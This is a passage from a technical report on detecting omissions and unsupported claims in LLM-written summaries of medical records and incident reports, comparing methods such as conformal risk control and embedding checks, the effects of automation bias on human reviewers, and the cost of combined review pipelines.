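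*OmitEHR* lists only sentences that score 0 on the coverage scale, so it also misses omitted details in sentences that the summary partly covers. A sentence gets a 1 if it supports something in the summary but adds a value, a time or a method that the summary lacks. The first sentence of the outage source would get a 1, because the summary mentions the failed attachments but not the hours or the ability to create cases. *OmitEHR* would miss both facts. In the 25 admissions, 25.1% of the checked sentences scored 1 and 25.0% scored 0, so listing both groups would catch more missing details but about double the number of candidates. Another option is to split sentences into single facts, but the developers kept whole sentences because splitting needs an LLM call for every note and can lose or alter details.

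A more basic problem is that the model learns what clinicians included in past summaries, which is not always what they should have included. Suppose the doctors at a hospital rarely mentioned that a patient lived alone, although this affects whether it is safe to send someone home. The model would learn to give such sentences a low score, and the search would overlook the same omission in an LLM's summary. An engineering department that trained a model on its old incident summaries would have the same problem if those summaries rarely gave the share of users affected.

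The blinded review can't reveal this kind of error, because the clinicians saw only sentences that one of the pipelines had ranked highly. Checking every item on a hand-written list, whatever its score, protects against gaps a team already knows about. To find other gaps, somebody has to read a sample of full records without the model's ranking.

### Conformal risk control

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds from a target for missed errors. Keeping a fixed 100 sentences is convenient, but it gives no estimate of how many omissions will be missed. The CARE system adds warnings to a medical summary without changing its text, flagging summary sentences that look unsupported and source sentences that look important but are missing from the summary.

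Unsupported sentences need only one threshold, so they are the easier case. An LLM judge gives each summary sentence a support score from 0 to 1, and the system flags those at or below the threshold. To set it, a team needs calibration documents, which are examples whose errors somebody has already labelled. It also chooses α, the highest acceptable risk that a document contains an unsupported sentence without a flag. *Conformal risk control* then picks the lowest threshold, and so the fewest flags, for which:

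(calibration documents with a missed error + 1) / (calibration documents + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 in the numerator treats the next document as a miss, which makes the rule slightly stricter than matching the rate in the calibration set. Suppose a team has 99 calibration documents and sets α at 0.15:

| Threshold | Documents with a missed error | Left side of the rule | Meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
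| 0.5 | 20 | 21/100 = 0.21 | No |
| 0.6 | 14 | 15/100 = 0.15 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 6 | 7/100 = 0.07 | Yes, with more flags |

The team would choose 0.6. The probability that a new document contains a missed error is then at most 15%, provided that the new document is similar enough to the calibration documents that any of them could equally well have come last. The guarantee no longer holds if the hospital changes its summarising model, opens a new department or starts to write longer notes. Bedi and colleagues found that thresholds were less reliable when carried over from documents of a different type or length. A team should therefore label new examples and recalibrate after any such change.

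### Two thresholds for omissions

To count as an omission, a source sentence has to pass two thresholds, one for importance and one for lack of coverage. The judge, GPT-5-mini, rates each source sentence five times. "Essential" counts as 1, "relevant" as 0.5 and "not relevant" as 0, and the system averages the five votes. Suppose the first sentence of the outage source gets three votes for "essential" and two for "relevant". Its importance is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.8. If the judge rates it partly covered all five times, its coverage is 0.5, and so is its lack of coverage.

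For medical consultations, the calibrated thresholds were 0.15 for importance and 0.05 for lack of coverage, so CARE would flag this sentence and alert a reader to the missing hours, unlike *OmitEHR*. However, it would also produce many more flags, because a coverage threshold that low excludes only sentences judged fully covered in all five votes.

The loss for a document is the share of its omissions that go unflagged, so missing 1 of 20 gives a loss of 5%. Calibrating one threshold and adding the other afterwards is unsafe because the added threshold removes some true omissions. When Bedi and colleagues tried this, the mean loss rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%, above the 15% target in all five tasks.

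The simple form of conformal risk control above doesn't cover choosing between pairs of thresholds, so for omissions CARE uses a related procedure called Learn-Then-Test. It tests 441 pairs in an order fixed in advance, starting with the pairs that flag the most. For each pair, a statistical test checks whether the calibration results are good enough to rule out a true mean loss above 15%. Testing stops at the first pair that fails, and the system uses the passing pair with the fewest flags. There is then at least a 95% probability that the chosen pair has a true mean loss of 15% or less.

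The test needs at least 19 calibration documents for any pair to pass at the 5% level. If the calibration set shows no loss, the p-value is 0.85ⁿ for *n* documents, which is 0.054 for 18 documents and 0.046 for 19. With fewer than 19, the system flags the entire source. With 50 to 100 documents, the number of flags was close to the number with a larger set.

### The cost of catching most omissions

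CARE met its target in all five tasks, but in three of them it flagged most of the source. The table gives means over 100 random splits of the data.

| Source | Sentences | Flagged | Omissions missed | Documents with a missed omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 7.9 | 26% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Medical consultations | 52.0 | 29% | 5.7% | 11.9% |
| Hospital discharge notes | 115.3 | 62% | 10.4% | 63.0% |
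| All notes from an admission | 358.5 | 66% | 9.1% | 93.6% |
| Biomedical articles | 169.3 | 72% | 7.4% | 55.9% |

A doctor who has to read two thirds of a 359-sentence record loses much of the benefit of a summary. In the longest records, the system found about nine in ten omissions, but the last column shows that it still missed at least one in nearly every record. Where a single omission could be dangerous, such as a drug allergy, checking for that fact separately is safer than relying on an average over all facts.

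The guarantee also depends on the calibration labels, which came from GPT-5. When two clinicians labelled the omissions in 15 consultations, the thresholds missed 6.7% of the omissions one clinician marked and 21.0% of those the other marked. The sample is too small to tell whether the true rate is above the 15% target, but the difference shows that the rate depends on who decides what an omission is. Bedi and colleagues recommend calibrating on clinicians' labels where they exist.

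In a small trial, three clinicians did 75 reviews, about half of them with CARE's flags. Clinicians marked 60.3% of omissions themselves with the flags and 50.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Counting omissions that only CARE flagged, which the clinician may have ignored, raises the 60.3% to 79.0%. A review took just over 11 minutes either way.

### Changing a fact in the source

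*COVERAGE-TRACE* tests whether a summary covers a fact by changing that fact in the source and measuring whether the summary becomes less probable, rather than by asking a judge. The user has to choose which fact to test, so the method measures coverage but doesn't determine which facts are important enough to include.

Suppose the fact is that the outage affected 100% of users. The program changes the source to "The failure affected 10% of users" and leaves the summary unchanged. A language model then calculates the summary's probability given each version of the source. "The outage affected everyone" should become less probable after the change, while the probability of a summary that doesn't mention the number of users should hardly change.

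For a summary *S* of *T* tokens and a source *X*, the model calculates the mean log-probability of each token, given the source and the tokens before it:

ℓ(*S* | *X*) = (1/*T*) × Σ log p(*sₜ* | *X*, *s₁* … *sₜ₋₁*)

With *X′* as the changed source, the effect of the change is:

Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X′*)

The omission score is −Δ, and a higher score means the summary is more likely to have left the fact out. If changing the share of users lowers ℓ from −1.20 to −1.45 for one summary, Δ is 0.25 and the score is −0.25. If the change lowers ℓ only from −1.30 to −1.31 for another summary, the score is −0.01, so the second summary is more likely to have omitted the share. The full method averages Δ over up to three replacements, such as 10%, 40% and 70%.

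The test set had 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary contained the chosen fact and the other lacked it but was otherwise the same. The method's AUROC ranged from 0.764 to 0.825 across four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The best text-only method, an entailment classifier, reached 0.640. When the researchers paired each summary with a change meant for another fact, AUROC fell to between 0.533 and 0.553, so the method responds to the chosen fact. Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it once, which is useful because deletion doesn't require a plausible alternative.

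However, the score also reacts to wording. Rewriting "100% of users" as "every user" keeps the meaning but can still change the probability of a summary that copied the original phrase. When the researchers measured the effect of such rewrites and subtracted it, AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624, about the level of the entailment classifier. This adjusted test used a single replacement and 76 of the pairs, but the drop is still large against the fairest comparison, the unadjusted single-replacement results of 0.713 to 0.779. A high score may therefore partly mean that the summary uses different words from the source, which is normal in a good summary.

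### Weighting facts by the diagnosis

An older method estimates salience from the decision the reader has to make. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) applied it to notes of conversations between doctors and patients. An LLM lists the facts in the conversation and marks those that the note leaves out in whole or in part, so dropping "severe" from "severe pain" counts as an omission. It also lists up to ten possible diagnoses, then rates how much each fact matters to that list, with a weight of 1 for critical facts, 0.5 for important ones and 0.1 for the rest.

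In the paper's example, a 49-year-old woman complains of fatigue and dizziness. The note omits her low haemoglobin (weight 1), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5), and three minor facts (0.1 each), including a trip to the mountains of Vermont. These weights add up to 1.8.

A low weight can be wrong if a minor fact is the only clue to an unlikely disease. The method therefore also groups facts that point to the same mechanism within a diagnosis and gives each fact a weight of 1 divided by the size of its group. Pain and swelling in the same joint both suggest inflammation, so each gets 0.5. If Lyme disease were among the possible diagnoses and the trip to Vermont were the only fact in its group, the trip would get a weight of 1. Each fact keeps the higher of its weights, which would raise the total for the note to 2.7.

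Schumacher and colleagues report that three doctors checked 330 facts and broadly agreed with the method. GPT-4 did the method's checking and also came first among the models tested, so the ranking is somewhat suspect. The models are also old now. The way of assigning weights is still useful because it puts the definition of a critical fact into practice, and an incident team could replace the diagnoses with the decisions on its own list.

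### Comparing word vectors on an ordinary computer

Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, developed EmbedKDECheck for hospitals that can't send records to an outside service and have no hardware for a large model. It runs on an ordinary processor with 2.4 GB of memory. The method represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with related meanings. It then estimates the density of the summary's word vectors around each source word. A source word with few summary words near it gets a high omission score, and the highest score becomes the score for the whole summary.

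In the paper's example, the source reads "The patient underwent hepatectomy and showed no postoperative infection" and the summary reads "The patient underwent surgery." Both "hepatectomy" and "infection" are far from the summary's words, so they get high scores. The method doesn't measure importance, so an omitted trivial detail could score just as high. It could also miss an important fact if the summary already uses similar words. For example, the outage summary already contains "customers", "support" and "cases", so the fact that customers could still create support cases adds little vocabulary.

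EmbedKDECheck reached an F1 of 0.91 on artificial French hospital reports, compared with 0.80 for two GPT-4 judges. But the researchers made the incomplete summaries by randomly deleting about half of each report's sentences before GPT-4 summarised the rest, and losing half a report is much easier to detect than losing one fact. An English version of the method had an AUROC of 0.501, about the same as guessing, on the pairs in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, which differ by a single fact. The method could be used to flag summaries that have lost a whole section of a record, but it shouldn't be the only check for a missing allergy.

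### Entailment, questions or one direct prompt

Teams that can use an LLM still have to decide how to ask it about coverage. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, compared three ways to find what an answer to a user's question had left out of its background texts:

- The entailment method splits all the texts into single statements, drops those that are irrelevant to the question, and checks which ones the answer entails.
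- The question-answering method works as it does for checking claims, but takes its questions from the background texts as well as from the evaluated answer.
- The direct method gives an LLM everything in one prompt and asks it to list the covered and missing facts.

All three produce the same score:

comprehensiveness = covered facts / (covered facts + missing facts)

The outage summary covers two of the team's five critical facts, so it would score 0.40. Counting the cause as relevant would lower the score to 2/6, or 0.33. As with the share of supported claims, the list of missing facts is more useful than the score.

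The direct method, which was the simplest, did surprisingly well. The researchers tested each method with five open models on two collections of conflicting texts, labelled to show which side of a conflict an answer had left out. The direct method's best average agreement with the labels was 85%, compared with 81% for question answering. The entailment method came last with every model. In a hand check of 50 outputs, the direct method was fully correct in 88%, question answering in 66% and entailment in 48%.

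Entailment also takes the most computation, because it compares statements in pairs. With 10 statements in the summary and 50 in the source, it needs 2 × 10 × 50 + 50 × 49 = 3,450 comparisons. Each comparison leaves out the surrounding text, which probably explains many of the errors.

Question answering depends less on the choice of model than the direct method does. Across the five models, its average result had a standard deviation of 0.009, compared with 0.044 for the direct method. In long texts, the direct method sometimes failed to match facts that the source and the answer worded differently. The two methods also gave different scores to the same answers. One model's answers averaged 0.71 by question answering and 0.83 by the direct method, so a team that changes its method can't compare new scores with old ones.

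These collections contain encyclopaedia-style facts and answers to questions, so the percentages may not apply to medical records or incident reports. The advantage of a single prompt is likely to shrink as the source grows, because the model has to judge hundreds of facts at once, both for their importance and for whether the summary covers them.

### Which method suits which budget

| What the team has | Suitable method | Main limitation |
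|---|---|---|
| A critical-fact list and any LLM | Ask about the coverage of each fact | Misses facts that are not on the list |
| Short sources and any LLM | Direct prompt for missing facts | Results depend on the model |
| Enough budget for several LLM calls per summary | Question answering | Errors in one step carry over to the next |
| Thousands of past summaries and a graphics processor | *OmitEHR* | Repeats the gaps in past summaries |
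| At least 50 labelled documents and time for review | CARE | Flags most of a long source |
| An open model that gives token probabilities | *COVERAGE-TRACE* | Reacts to wording, and needs a chosen fact |
| An ordinary computer and no outside service | EmbedKDECheck | Detects only large losses |

Most teams should start with the method in the first row, because it is inexpensive and covers the facts they already know are harmful to omit. Adding a direct prompt for other missing facts takes one more call. For hospital records and other long sources, a search that ranks sentences by salience is worth the extra work. A team without past summaries can have an LLM do the ranking for less than a dollar per record.

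None of these methods requires access to the model that wrote the summary. *COVERAGE-TRACE* needs token probabilities, but they can come from a different model. The other methods need only the source and the summary.

A team could also combine *OmitEHR*'s learned salience scores with CARE's calibration, which works with any scoring model. Better scores would mean fewer flags for the same target. Neither paper tested this combination, and the team would still have to label its own calibration documents.

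## Verification by people

A reviewer has to decide which flags from automatic checks are right and look for errors that the checks missed. The reviewer reads the source, judges each cause and its status, looks for missing facts and records the decision, since a signature alone shows only that somebody accepted the text.

Courts and hospitals still rely on signatures. In March 2026, New York's court system adopted a policy with a model rule for judges. The rule requires people who file documents written with AI to "carefully review" them, and their signature certifies that they did. James Bryan Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that reading the output can expose a false citation but not a missing precedent. Medical guidance is similarly vague. AI scribes draft notes from consultations, and according to *Regulating the drafting fiction*, one guide on them asks clinicians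 to confirm that the text is "true, accurate, and complete". Manitoba's medical regulator tells doctors to "verify and validate" AI-generated content, but neither phrase tells them to check the transcript.

Some errors look like ordinary facts to a reader who doesn't have the source. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that two of three commercial scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. The doctor who made the call could spot the error, but a colleague who reads only the note may not.

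Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital. The 56 who used generative AI for documentation at least weekly reported checking 70% of its outputs line by line, on average. Thirty-six of them had found at least one error that could have affected a patient. The percentages are the users' own estimates, and checking line by line could also mean reading the output carefully without opening the record.

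### How many errors reviewers catch

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. The PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the 20. Only one physician corrected all four, yet 90% agreed the drafts were trustworthy.

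Fox and colleagues add that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The physicians had the patient's short message in front of them along with the draft, which may explain how they noticed omissions despite the argument that reading can't reveal what is absent. Noticing that a summary lacks one fact from a 40-page record is probably much harder.

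Four faulty drafts are too few to estimate a general rate reliably. The replies also weren't sent to real patients, so the physicians may have been less careful than usual. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, which gave the physicians more reason to be suspicious than a good system would.

A study of naturally occurring errors can't measure what share of them readers catch unless someone independently finds all the errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them for errors and possible harm. The physicians could report only the errors they noticed. For legal work, James Bryan Williams found studies of how often particular tools fail, but none that measured how likely a reader is to catch a failure.

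### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a program's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

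| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The figures compare results for correct and incorrect suggestions, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done without a suggestion. Checking a report also differs from rating an image, because a reviewer can look for the sentence that states the cause.

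Well-written text may encourage the same trust, though the review found no study that tested this directly. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 readers with machine-learning expertise to rate research abstracts. The readers couldn't reliably tell which ones a model had written. They rated abstracts that a model had edited highest for clarity and trustworthiness, and those it had written entirely lowest. The study measured impressions rather than accuracy, but it suggests that polishing a text can make it seem more trustworthy.

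In the Romanian survey, users who trusted AI more checked a smaller share of its outputs (Spearman correlation −0.31). Trust may make people check less. People who check less may also find fewer errors, and so have less reason to lose their trust.

### Limited time and false reassurance

The experiments with physicians and radiologists didn't compare hurried reviewers with unhurried ones, but *Counting the Bandages* (2026) offers indirect evidence. Its reviewer was a model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which allowed precise control over the number of checks. The model reviewed faulty drafts with a limit on how many lines it could look up. It caught none of them with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. A person who knows the case might catch some errors from the draft alone, but haste also reduces the number of checks a person makes.

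The instructions put the cost of a lookup at 3 minutes and the cost of a missed error at 10 hours. Checking all nine lines therefore takes 27 minutes. If a share *q* of drafts is faulty, a full check saves an average of 600*q* minutes, so it is worthwhile when:

600*q* > 27, or *q* > 4.5%

In another test, 30% of the drafts were faulty. When the model reviewing them was told the rate was 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft than when it was told the true rate. Checking less was sensible given the 3% figure, because a full check would have taken 27 minutes and saved an expected 18. At the true rate, the expected saving was 180 minutes. People may respond less consistently than the model did, but a team should still give its reviewers an error rate measured on its own documents rather than a supplier's figure.

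Medical Economics (2026) discusses whether doctors' schedules leave time for reviewing notes. It also reports that UC Davis watched for physicians who stopped editing drafts altogether, which it treated as a warning sign. Better drafts would also reduce editing, so a manager needs to recheck some of the physician's notes before drawing a conclusion.

### Evidence spans beside the claims

An evidence span makes each check faster. If it cut a lookup from 3 minutes to 30 seconds, checking nine lines would take 4.5 minutes, and a full check would be worthwhile even at an error rate of 0.75%.

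Links lead from the summary's claims to the source, so a reviewer who relies on them can miss facts that the summary omits. The example summary said only that customers could not attach files and that engineers switched off the feature. A reviewer who followed its two links would open the first and third sentences of the source and find support for both claims. She would have no reason to open the second, which says that the failure affected every user.

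Models reading whole notes were similarly weak at detecting missing facts. Fox and colleagues tested eight ways of prompting a model to judge notes. When a fact had been added or altered, these methods ranked the flawed note below the correct version in 79% to 94% of cases. When a fact had been removed, they did so in 50% to 63% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The physicians in the message experiment showed no such difference between added and missing facts, but they had no evidence links to follow. A team can find out if links narrow its reviewers' attention by removing facts from some summaries and comparing how often reviewers notice the omissions with and without links.

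### Reading the source first

A reviewer who reads the source before the draft can list the important facts and then look for each one. This replaces the vague question "Is anything missing?" with a series of specific ones. Fox and colleagues found that the change helped models considerably:

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best scored judge reading the whole note | 8.3% | 6.5% |
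| Separate steps to list the facts and check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt containing both steps | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the third method missed more than 60% of the notes with an omission. The evidence also comes from models, not people, though a list could help people for a similar reason. Without one, a reviewer has to remember what belongs in the summary while reading sentences that may be correct and convincing.

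A colleague's earlier summary is not a safe substitute for the source. Models audited 98 notes that clinicians had written as reference answers and reported material differences from the transcript in every one. In one note, "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis.

### Writing the cause before seeing the model's

The mammogram results are a good reason to hide the proposed cause until the reviewer has written her own, with its status and a quotation. Fox and colleagues distinguish an *endorsement*, in which a clinician sees the machine's answer and doesn't object, from a *measurement*, in which the clinician answers without seeing it. A high endorsement rate may mean the model is accurate, or that reviewers seldom object.

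The reviewer also needs more choices than "right" and "wrong". In a small study reported in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), a clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries. One summary in each pair came from a record to which the researchers had added an unsupported possible diagnosis, but the clinician didn't know which. For each summary, the clinician noted whether it presented the condition as confirmed, as possible, or as absent or excluded. A reviewer with the same choices would notice that a summary had turned "We suspect the configuration change" into a finding, but might accept the summary if asked only whether the cause was right.

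None of the experiments with people tested this design on incident reports. It takes little effort to try, because the reviewer writes only one line before opening the draft.

### A second reviewer

The message experiment gives a rough idea of what a second reviewer would add. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each faulty draft. If a hospital had picked two of them at random, the chance that both had missed a given error would be at least:

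13/20 × 12/19 = 0.41

Two reviewers would therefore have missed at least 41% of the errors, compared with about 67% for one. This assumes that they work separately and that one objection is enough to stop a draft. A second reviewer who can see the first one's approval may accept it without checking the draft.

When two reviewers disagree, they can discuss the case or ask a third person to decide. Tran and colleagues settled disagreements over labels in cloud incident reports by discussion, whereas *OmitEHR* used a third annotator. Discussion doesn't require another person, but a senior colleague may prevail for reasons unrelated to the text. Showing a third person both judgements without names avoids this.

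### Specialists and general reviewers

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others, but all 27 were specialists, so the study didn't test general reviewers. In the outage example, a network engineer would be more likely to see that the fault affected the "backend service" but did not start there. However, she might also approve "configuration change" for the source that lacks the cause sentence, because she knows it is true. Specialists should therefore judge the causes, but they should be required to quote the source for each one. A trained general reviewer can check dates, numbers and names.

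### When experts disagree

Specialists often disagree even when they follow the same written rules. For *OmitEHR*, two internal medicine clinicians separately judged how fully a hospital summary reflected each of 300 source sentences. Their weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.647.

Written definitions probably help. In a study by Fox and colleagues, two clinicians used a written scale to grade the severity of 32 errors. They matched the study's grade in 25 cases and were one grade away in the other seven. Each clinician graded different errors, so these figures don't measure how well the two agreed with each other.

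If reviewers disagree about what the source says, each should quote the relevant passage, which will often show that one of them misread or overlooked it. If they disagree about whether a fact is important, the summary should usually keep it, because an extra sentence does the reader less harm than a missing critical fact. Fox and colleagues did the opposite when their two grading models disagreed, and used the lower severity grade. That is a cautious choice for a research benchmark, but underrating an error is more harmful for a safety team.

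Reviewers can also agree on a source's wording but disagree about whether it states a cause. This might happen with the Slack report, which has no causal word between the code change and the failed uploads. Whoever settles the disagreement should ask whether a reader could accept both sentences and still doubt that the change caused the failures. If not, the cause is stated, and the team can add the case to its written rules as an example.

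If the question remains open, the summary should keep the source's wording and the review record should contain both opinions. The status "disputed" is wrong here because it means the source itself reports a dispute.

### Should a model draft the incident report?

So far, the incident report has been the source, but some organisations also want models to help investigate incidents and write the reports. Jin, Bei and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Cycle of Recurring Failures*, argue for this at a large bank, where teams disputed responsibility and recorded symptoms instead of causes. Their system used GPT-4o to ask "Why?" up to five times, drawing on incident data, code and change records. Of the problems previously blamed on outside factors, such as management or vendors, it traced over 70% to the bank's own code or a lack of automation. The paper reports that later reviews confirmed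 the system's findings in 95% of cases and that major incidents fell by 45% over a year.

These results are hard to interpret. Three of the four authors worked at the bank, and the paper has no comparison group for the fall in incidents. It also doesn't report the number of cases behind the 95% or whether the reviewers had already seen the model's answer. If they had, the 95% measures how often they endorsed that answer.

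The evidence on saved time comes from medicine and is mixed. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* cites a study of 8,581 clinicians in which those who adopted AI scribes spent 13.4 fewer minutes on patient records per eight scheduled hours. For messages to patients, TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that staff at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts. The system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to review. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations in which drafts were often too long or contained inaccurate details that physicians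 had to correct. Time measurements also don't show whether people reviewed a draft efficiently or skipped the review.

The objection to LLM drafting is that writing is part of the investigation. An engineer who has to explain why a load balancer change stopped file uploads must find out that the attachment server was not ready to move, and will probably ask why nobody knew. If the engineer instead receives a draft with the sentence "A configuration change caused the outage", the explanation seems complete and there is less reason to ask. *From authoring to editing* raises a similar concern about trainee doctors. Studies of AI scribes have measured time and workload, but not whether doctors who only edit notes still develop the reasoning they used to develop by writing them. A similar loss is plausible for incident reports, but its size is also unknown.

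If a model drafts a report with an invented cause and the engineer signs it, that cause becomes part of the source. A summary that repeats it as a finding is then faithful to the source, so no later comparison between the two will expose the error.

How much this matters depends on whether the investigation is finished. If engineers already know the cause of a routine failure, a model can safely write it up for them. For a new or serious failure, it is better for engineers to write the causal section before a model drafts the timeline and impact description.

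### A review form for the outage

This form applies to the invented summary that gave the switched-off attachment feature as the cause of the outage. The source includes the sentence stating the cause. The reviewer fills in the first three rows before opening the draft.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source read | Sentences 1–4, all |
| Critical facts | 18 July 2022, 08:30 to 14:00; all users affected; creating cases still worked; feature switched off during the work |
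| Reviewer's cause, status and quotation | Configuration change in the load balancer; finding; "A configuration change in the load balancer had made the file upload service unreachable." |
| Cause in the draft | Engineers had switched off the attachment feature |
| Judgement of that cause | Unsupported: they switched it off "while they worked on the problem" |
| Other claims | Seven checked, seven supported |
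| Missing critical facts | None |
| Decision | Correct the cause, keep the switched-off feature as a temporary measure, and check again |
| Record | Reviewer, date, version of the source, minutes spent |

The decision mentions the feature because deleting the incorrect cause would also delete a critical fact. The corrected summary needs a separate sentence saying that engineers switched off the feature while they worked on the problem.

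The next table estimates the minutes this takes for the 55-word source and for a 2,000-word report, each with a summary of eight claims.

| Step | 55-word source | 2,000-word report |
|---|---|---|
| Read the source and list the critical facts | 1 | 12 |
| Write the cause, status and quotation | 1 | 2 |
| Check the eight claims | 2 | 7 |
| Look for missing facts | 1 | 2 |
| Record the decision | 1 | 1 |
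| Total | 6 | 24 |

The estimate for the longer report assumes a reading speed of 200 words a minute and 50 seconds per claim. The 50 seconds comes from Fox and colleagues, whose physician reviewed 70 items in 58 minutes. That physician had helped design the study, so a new reviewer may be slower. The other figures are guesses that a team should replace with its own times after 20 or 30 reports. At 24 minutes each, 100 reports a week would take one person 40 hours, and a second independent reviewer would double that.

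## Combining the checks and estimating the errors that remain

Reviewing 1,000 incident reports by hand at 24 minutes each would take 400 hours. Most teams don't have that much time, so they need automatic checks to help them choose which outputs a person should review, and a way to estimate how many errors remain in the rest.

### The order of the checks

The cheapest checks go first.

| Check | Cost per report | Passes on | Blocks | Escalates |
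|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Almost nothing | Records without a failure, to the second model | Missing fields, invalid statuses, quotations missing from the source | Doubtful numbers, names, hedges, denials and causal links, to a reviewer |
| Second model (checks claims and looks for omissions) | Cents | Outputs without an objection, to the database | Nothing | Unsupported causes and missing critical facts, to a reviewer |
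| Human review | Minutes | Confirmed outputs to the database, changed ones back to the first two checks | Outputs whose cause nobody can settle | Disagreements, to a second reviewer |

Failing a rule can be enough to reject an output, but an output that passes every rule should still go to the second model. Some deployed systems skip that step when an output passes a simpler check. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a support chatbot at the delivery company DoorDash that first checks how similar its answers are to help articles. An LLM then inspects only the answers that differ too much from the articles. The company reports 90% fewer hallucinations but doesn't explain how it measured them. In a root-cause field, this arrangement would accept the switched-off attachment feature as the cause, because that wrong answer closely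 resembles the source.

### Checking repaired outputs again

A model that corrects an error can introduce another. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) traces how this happens. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory, and GPT-4.1-mini compared each claim with passages from European guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the claims that GPT-4.1-mini had refuted, for up to three rounds. The researchers ran all 160 questions three times under each of four search settings, which gave 1,920 final answers.

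The researchers audited all 606 claims that the checker refuted in the first round and found that only 284 were wrong. The checker was mistaken about 235, and the other 87 agreed with another source or another version of the guidelines. The final answers still contained 49 wrong claims that the checker refuted, 17 of which the corrections had introduced.

Many of the new errors began as false alarms, in which the checker rejected a correct claim and the writer had to change it. Of 75 distinct claims that the checker wrongly refuted, 15 became errors and 17 became weaker statements. In the outage example, a model told that "configuration change in the load balancer" is unsupported might replace it with "a technical problem", which would pass the check but no longer help an engineer.

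Repairing a summary can also change parts that were fine. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 often altered a summary's content significantly while correcting it. The paper's own prompts produced edits closer to human ones, and several rounds of editing made the summaries more faithful than a single round did.

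A person should therefore confirm an objection to a cause before anyone changes the entry. The rules and the second model should then recheck every changed output, including for omissions, because deleting a false sentence can also delete a critical fact.

### A batch of 1,000 reports

The rates in this example are invented, and a team should replace them with its own. At the start, 50 of the 1,000 records contain an unsupported cause and 150 of the summaries omit one critical fact.

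| Step | Unsupported causes | Critical omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at the start | 50 | 150 |
| Caught by rules | 20 (40%) | 0 |
| False alarms from rules | 19 (2% of 950) | 0 |
| Caught by the second model | 21 (70% of the remaining 30) | 60 (40%) |
| False alarms from the second model | 47 (5% of 931) | 51 (6% of 850) |
| Flags for reviewers | 107 | 111 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 33 (80% of 41) | 54 (90% of 60) |
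| Correct entries that reviewers spoil | 2 (3% of 66) | 0 |
| **Errors left** | **19** | **96** |
| Reviewer hours | 10.7 (6 minutes per flag) | 7.4 (4 minutes per flag) |

The second model's omission rates are close to those of the best prompt that Fox and colleagues tested. The reviewers do much better here than the physicians who checked drafted messages, assuming that flags show them where to look.

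Reviewers spend about 18 hours instead of 400. Unsupported causes fall from 5% to 1.9%, but omissions fall only from 15% to 9.6%. Between 96 and 115 of the 1,000 outputs are still wrong, depending on how often both errors occur in the same output. Most of the remaining errors are omissions, which can't be seen from the total alone.

The reviewed causes are also less reliable than the unreviewed ones. Ten of the 107 reviewed causes are still wrong (9.3%), compared with 9 of the other 893 (1.0%), because the checks sent the most doubtful entries to the reviewers. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among outputs that nobody reviewed:

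error rate among unreviewed outputs = error rate at the start × share of errors not flagged / share of outputs not reviewed

For causes this is 0.05 × 0.18 / 0.893 = 0.010, and for omissions it is 0.15 × 0.60 / 0.889 = 0.101. The formula doesn't cover errors that reviewers miss or introduce, so a team has to count those separately.

### What a stricter setting costs

Making the second model stricter catches more errors and raises more false alarms. The next table keeps the other assumptions the same.

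| Setting of the second model | Flags | Reviewer hours | Errors left |
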